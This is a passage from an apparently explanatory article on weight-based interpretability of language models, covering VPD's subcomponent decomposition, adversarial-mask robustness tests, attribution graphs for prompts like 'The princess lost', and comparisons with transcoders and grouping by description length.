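The network that predicts importance is much larger than in SPD. It is an eight-layer transformer that reads the inputs to every weight matrix at every token position. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it was trained to describe. Reading inputs from every layer lets it take into account whether later layers use what a subcomponent writes. However, it also reads activations close to the output, so it could in principle pick subcomponents that happen to produce the right answer but that the model doesn't rely on. The random and adversarial masks are the main protection against this, because they restore varying amounts of the subcomponents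 it leaves out.

### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

Christensen and colleagues applied SPD to small transformers in 2025, before VPD. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, Christensen's group identified induction heads in a model trained on a toy induction task and decomposed a single layer of GPT-2 small, but did not test the results with adversarial masks.

VPD decomposed every weight matrix in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. It allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across the 24 decomposed matrices, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. An average of 205 were important on each token, with 45 in the first layer, 19 in the second, 50 in the third and 92 in the last.

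The team measured how well the model predicted text with different masks. The last column shows how far through its original training the model had reached the same loss:

| What remains | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
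| Only importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing every subcomponent with an importance of zero does more harm than randomly scaling them down, so together these subcomponents still contribute something.

Adversarial masks do much more harm. The KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives 67.2, so removing the wrong combination of "unimportant" subcomponents can do about 60% as much damage by this measure.

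Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition should be more robust than this, but not perfectly so. Adversarial masks can make the small amounts of interference from inactive mechanisms add up, so a decomposition that withstood every mask might have to count all those mechanisms as important. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging it by the removals researchers actually want to make.

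A decomposition could also appear to work well on each input by using a different specialised subcomponent every time. VPD discourages this because its masks partly restore the subcomponents specialised for other inputs, and their combined output would be wrong. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as capacity varied from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders for the same model used more features as their dictionaries grew.

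### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also used VPD, per-layer transcoders and CLTs to replace all four of the model's MLPs at once. Their sparsity is hard to compare fairly because a CLT feature can write to four layers, while VPD needs subcomponents in two matrices for each MLP. The team therefore counted active units per module, active units per MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD damaged the model's predictions less at a given sparsity on all three measures.

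But the test measured the model's final output, which VPD trains on, whereas the transcoders had trained on each MLP's output. When the team gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. They report that VPD still handled a mismatch between training and test objectives better than the transcoders did. None of the three counts includes the large network that chooses VPD's subcomponents.

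To compare interpretability, a language model was asked to find the one text in a set that did not activate a given unit. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output. The case for VPD therefore depends less on sparsity or readable units than on whether it describes the computation more accurately.

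### Tracing a prediction through the pieces

An attribution graph made from subcomponents has edges between pieces of the original weights. If a is the strength of the signal a subcomponent reads, the edge from source s to target t is

edge = (∂aₜ/∂aₛ) · aₛ · gₛ

The calculation blocks gradients that pass through any other subcomponent, so the edge includes only the direct effect, which may skip several layers. Since the source writes at one layer, the edge can't combine contributions from different layers that cancel out, as a CLT's can. But the original nonlinearities remain, so the edge is only a local estimate and has the same weakness as APD's gradient scores when an attention head is already focused on one position.

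Bushnaq and colleagues made two graphs for the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. For each graph, they kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances to find which subcomponents were needed for this prediction. They used random and adversarial masks for the first graph and the importances themselves as masks for the second.

| Probability of "her" | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
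|---|---|---|
| Importances used as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The graph of six subcomponents gives an appealing explanation with two paths. In one, the first layer's MLP detects something female at "princess", and the last layer's attention carries this information to "lost". In the other, the third layer's MLP responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Both paths also appear in the larger graph, and the six subcomponents still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

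These pieces are evidently enough to produce the answer, but they are not the whole computation. They make the answer more likely than the original model does because the pieces that support other answers are missing. The adversarial masks can restore those pieces and make "her" almost impossible. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects much research that finds circuits by masking parts of a network. Even their larger graph is incomplete, since adversarial masks lower the probability of "her" to 0.443.

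After a second prompt, which opens an angle bracket and lists "u,v", the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the graph's second-layer attention outputs from the original model lowered this to 0.015. When the same pieces were removed from the graph, the probability was 0.021 with adversarial masks but about 1 with the importances as masks. Without the adversarial test, a researcher would have concluded that this layer didn't matter.

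This graph also contains a likely multi-step circuit. The second layer's attention carries information about the open bracket to "v", where it helps activate a third-layer query that matches opening brackets. The third layer's attention then adds more detail about the type of bracket. When the team removed the third layer's attention outputs, the model still predicted a bracket but was much less likely to choose an angle bracket. The edges and removals both support this two-step sequence, though no one knows the full circuit well enough to check the graph against it.

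The team also edited a subcomponent directly. They deliberately picked an easy case, a subcomponent in the third layer that responded to the first character of emoticons, and changed its output so that the model completed emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but small add-on matrices trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

### One attention pattern across several heads

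VPD decomposes attention matrices in the same way as MLP matrices. A subcomponent of the query or key matrix covers all the heads in its layer, so a single piece can describe a computation that several heads share. As with features, the attention score in each head is a sum over pairs:

score in head h = Σ aᵢ · aⱼ · (uᵢₕ · uⱼₕ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the signals that a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent read, and uᵢₕ and uⱼₕ are the parts of their write directions that belong to head h. The model rotates these vectors according to the distance between the two tokens. The second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

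One pair of subcomponents accounts for most of this layer's attention to recent tokens. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had almost no visible effect. The heads seem to copy somewhat different information from the previous token, though the evidence for this is weak.

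Another query subcomponent shows why activity and importance can differ. It is strongly active on most forms of verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there", because two attention-key subcomponents respond to those words. In "she is", the query is strong but has no matching key, so removing the query subcomponent changes little. This part of the circuit is imprecise, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

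### What the methods join in advance

Each method decides differently which parts of a cross-layer component to join during training and which to leave for later analysis.

| Method | Shared across layers by construction | Left to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | One activation for all layers | Which layers compute the feature |
| CLT | One activation, with outputs to later layers | Whether those outputs need intermediate steps |
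| APD | One bundle of weights, selected as a whole | How its layers depend on one another |
| SPD and VPD | Nothing in a subcomponent | Which subcomponents form one component |

VPD is more likely to leave one mechanism in several pieces, whereas a crosscoder or CLT can merge two steps. The original weights can help researchers reassemble the mechanism, but a grouping method based only on activity doesn't use the weights.

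### Grouping by description length

VPD can group subcomponents automatically, starting with each one separate and merging groups step by step until the total description length stops falling. As in APD, the description length includes a constant α that sets the balance between the number of components and their complexity. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were interpretable without them. One group on the bracket prompt includes value subcomponents from the second and third layers, all important mainly on left angle brackets.

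The formula that Braun and colleagues proposed for APD shows when such a method would merge two groups. It compares the bits saved on group names with a charge of α bits for each idle rank-one subcomponent. With 10,000 groups, a name takes about 13.3 bits. If α is also 13.3, two single subcomponents merge when the network uses both more often than it uses only one. Two circuits of three subcomponents each merge only if the network uses both more than three times as often as it uses only one. Larger circuits are therefore harder to merge by mistake, provided that their own subcomponents have already been grouped.

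This protection fails for circuits that are nearly always active. The query and key subcomponents behind attention to recent tokens would merge, but a key subcomponent in the last layer would merge with them too, because it is important on almost every token, whether or not it depends on them. The rule would leave out another key subcomponent that works with the same query subcomponent to attend to punctuation, because it is important on only 16% of tokens. The query subcomponent belongs to both behaviours, but step-by-step merging puts it in only one group.

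VPD's method also compares importances only at the same token position. In the "princess" example, the pieces that detect something female are important at "princess", while the piece that writes the result is important at "lost", so the method can't use the relation between them. Bushnaq and colleagues give induction as another case, because the query and key subcomponents for one induction step may never be important at the same position.

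Researchers could look for inputs that use one suspected circuit without the other, or compare the directions that earlier subcomponents write with those that later ones read. If two subcomponents are linked only through the residual stream, a dot product near zero between the first one's write direction and the second one's read direction would be evidence against a direct connection. The two subcomponents could still belong to the same component, since their layers could be working in parallel.

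Grouping subcomponents after training has another drawback. If the two subcomponents that cancel each other were grouped into one component, a single mask would scale them equally and hide both contributions again. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that masking subcomponents separately is therefore a stricter test than masking the finished components, and they suggest grouping during training instead.

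The SPD paper also mentions the possibility of a subcomponent with one rank-one piece in every matrix of the network. A mechanism could then span every layer and still count as one subcomponent, but the loss would again reward joining unrelated pieces that the network usually uses together.
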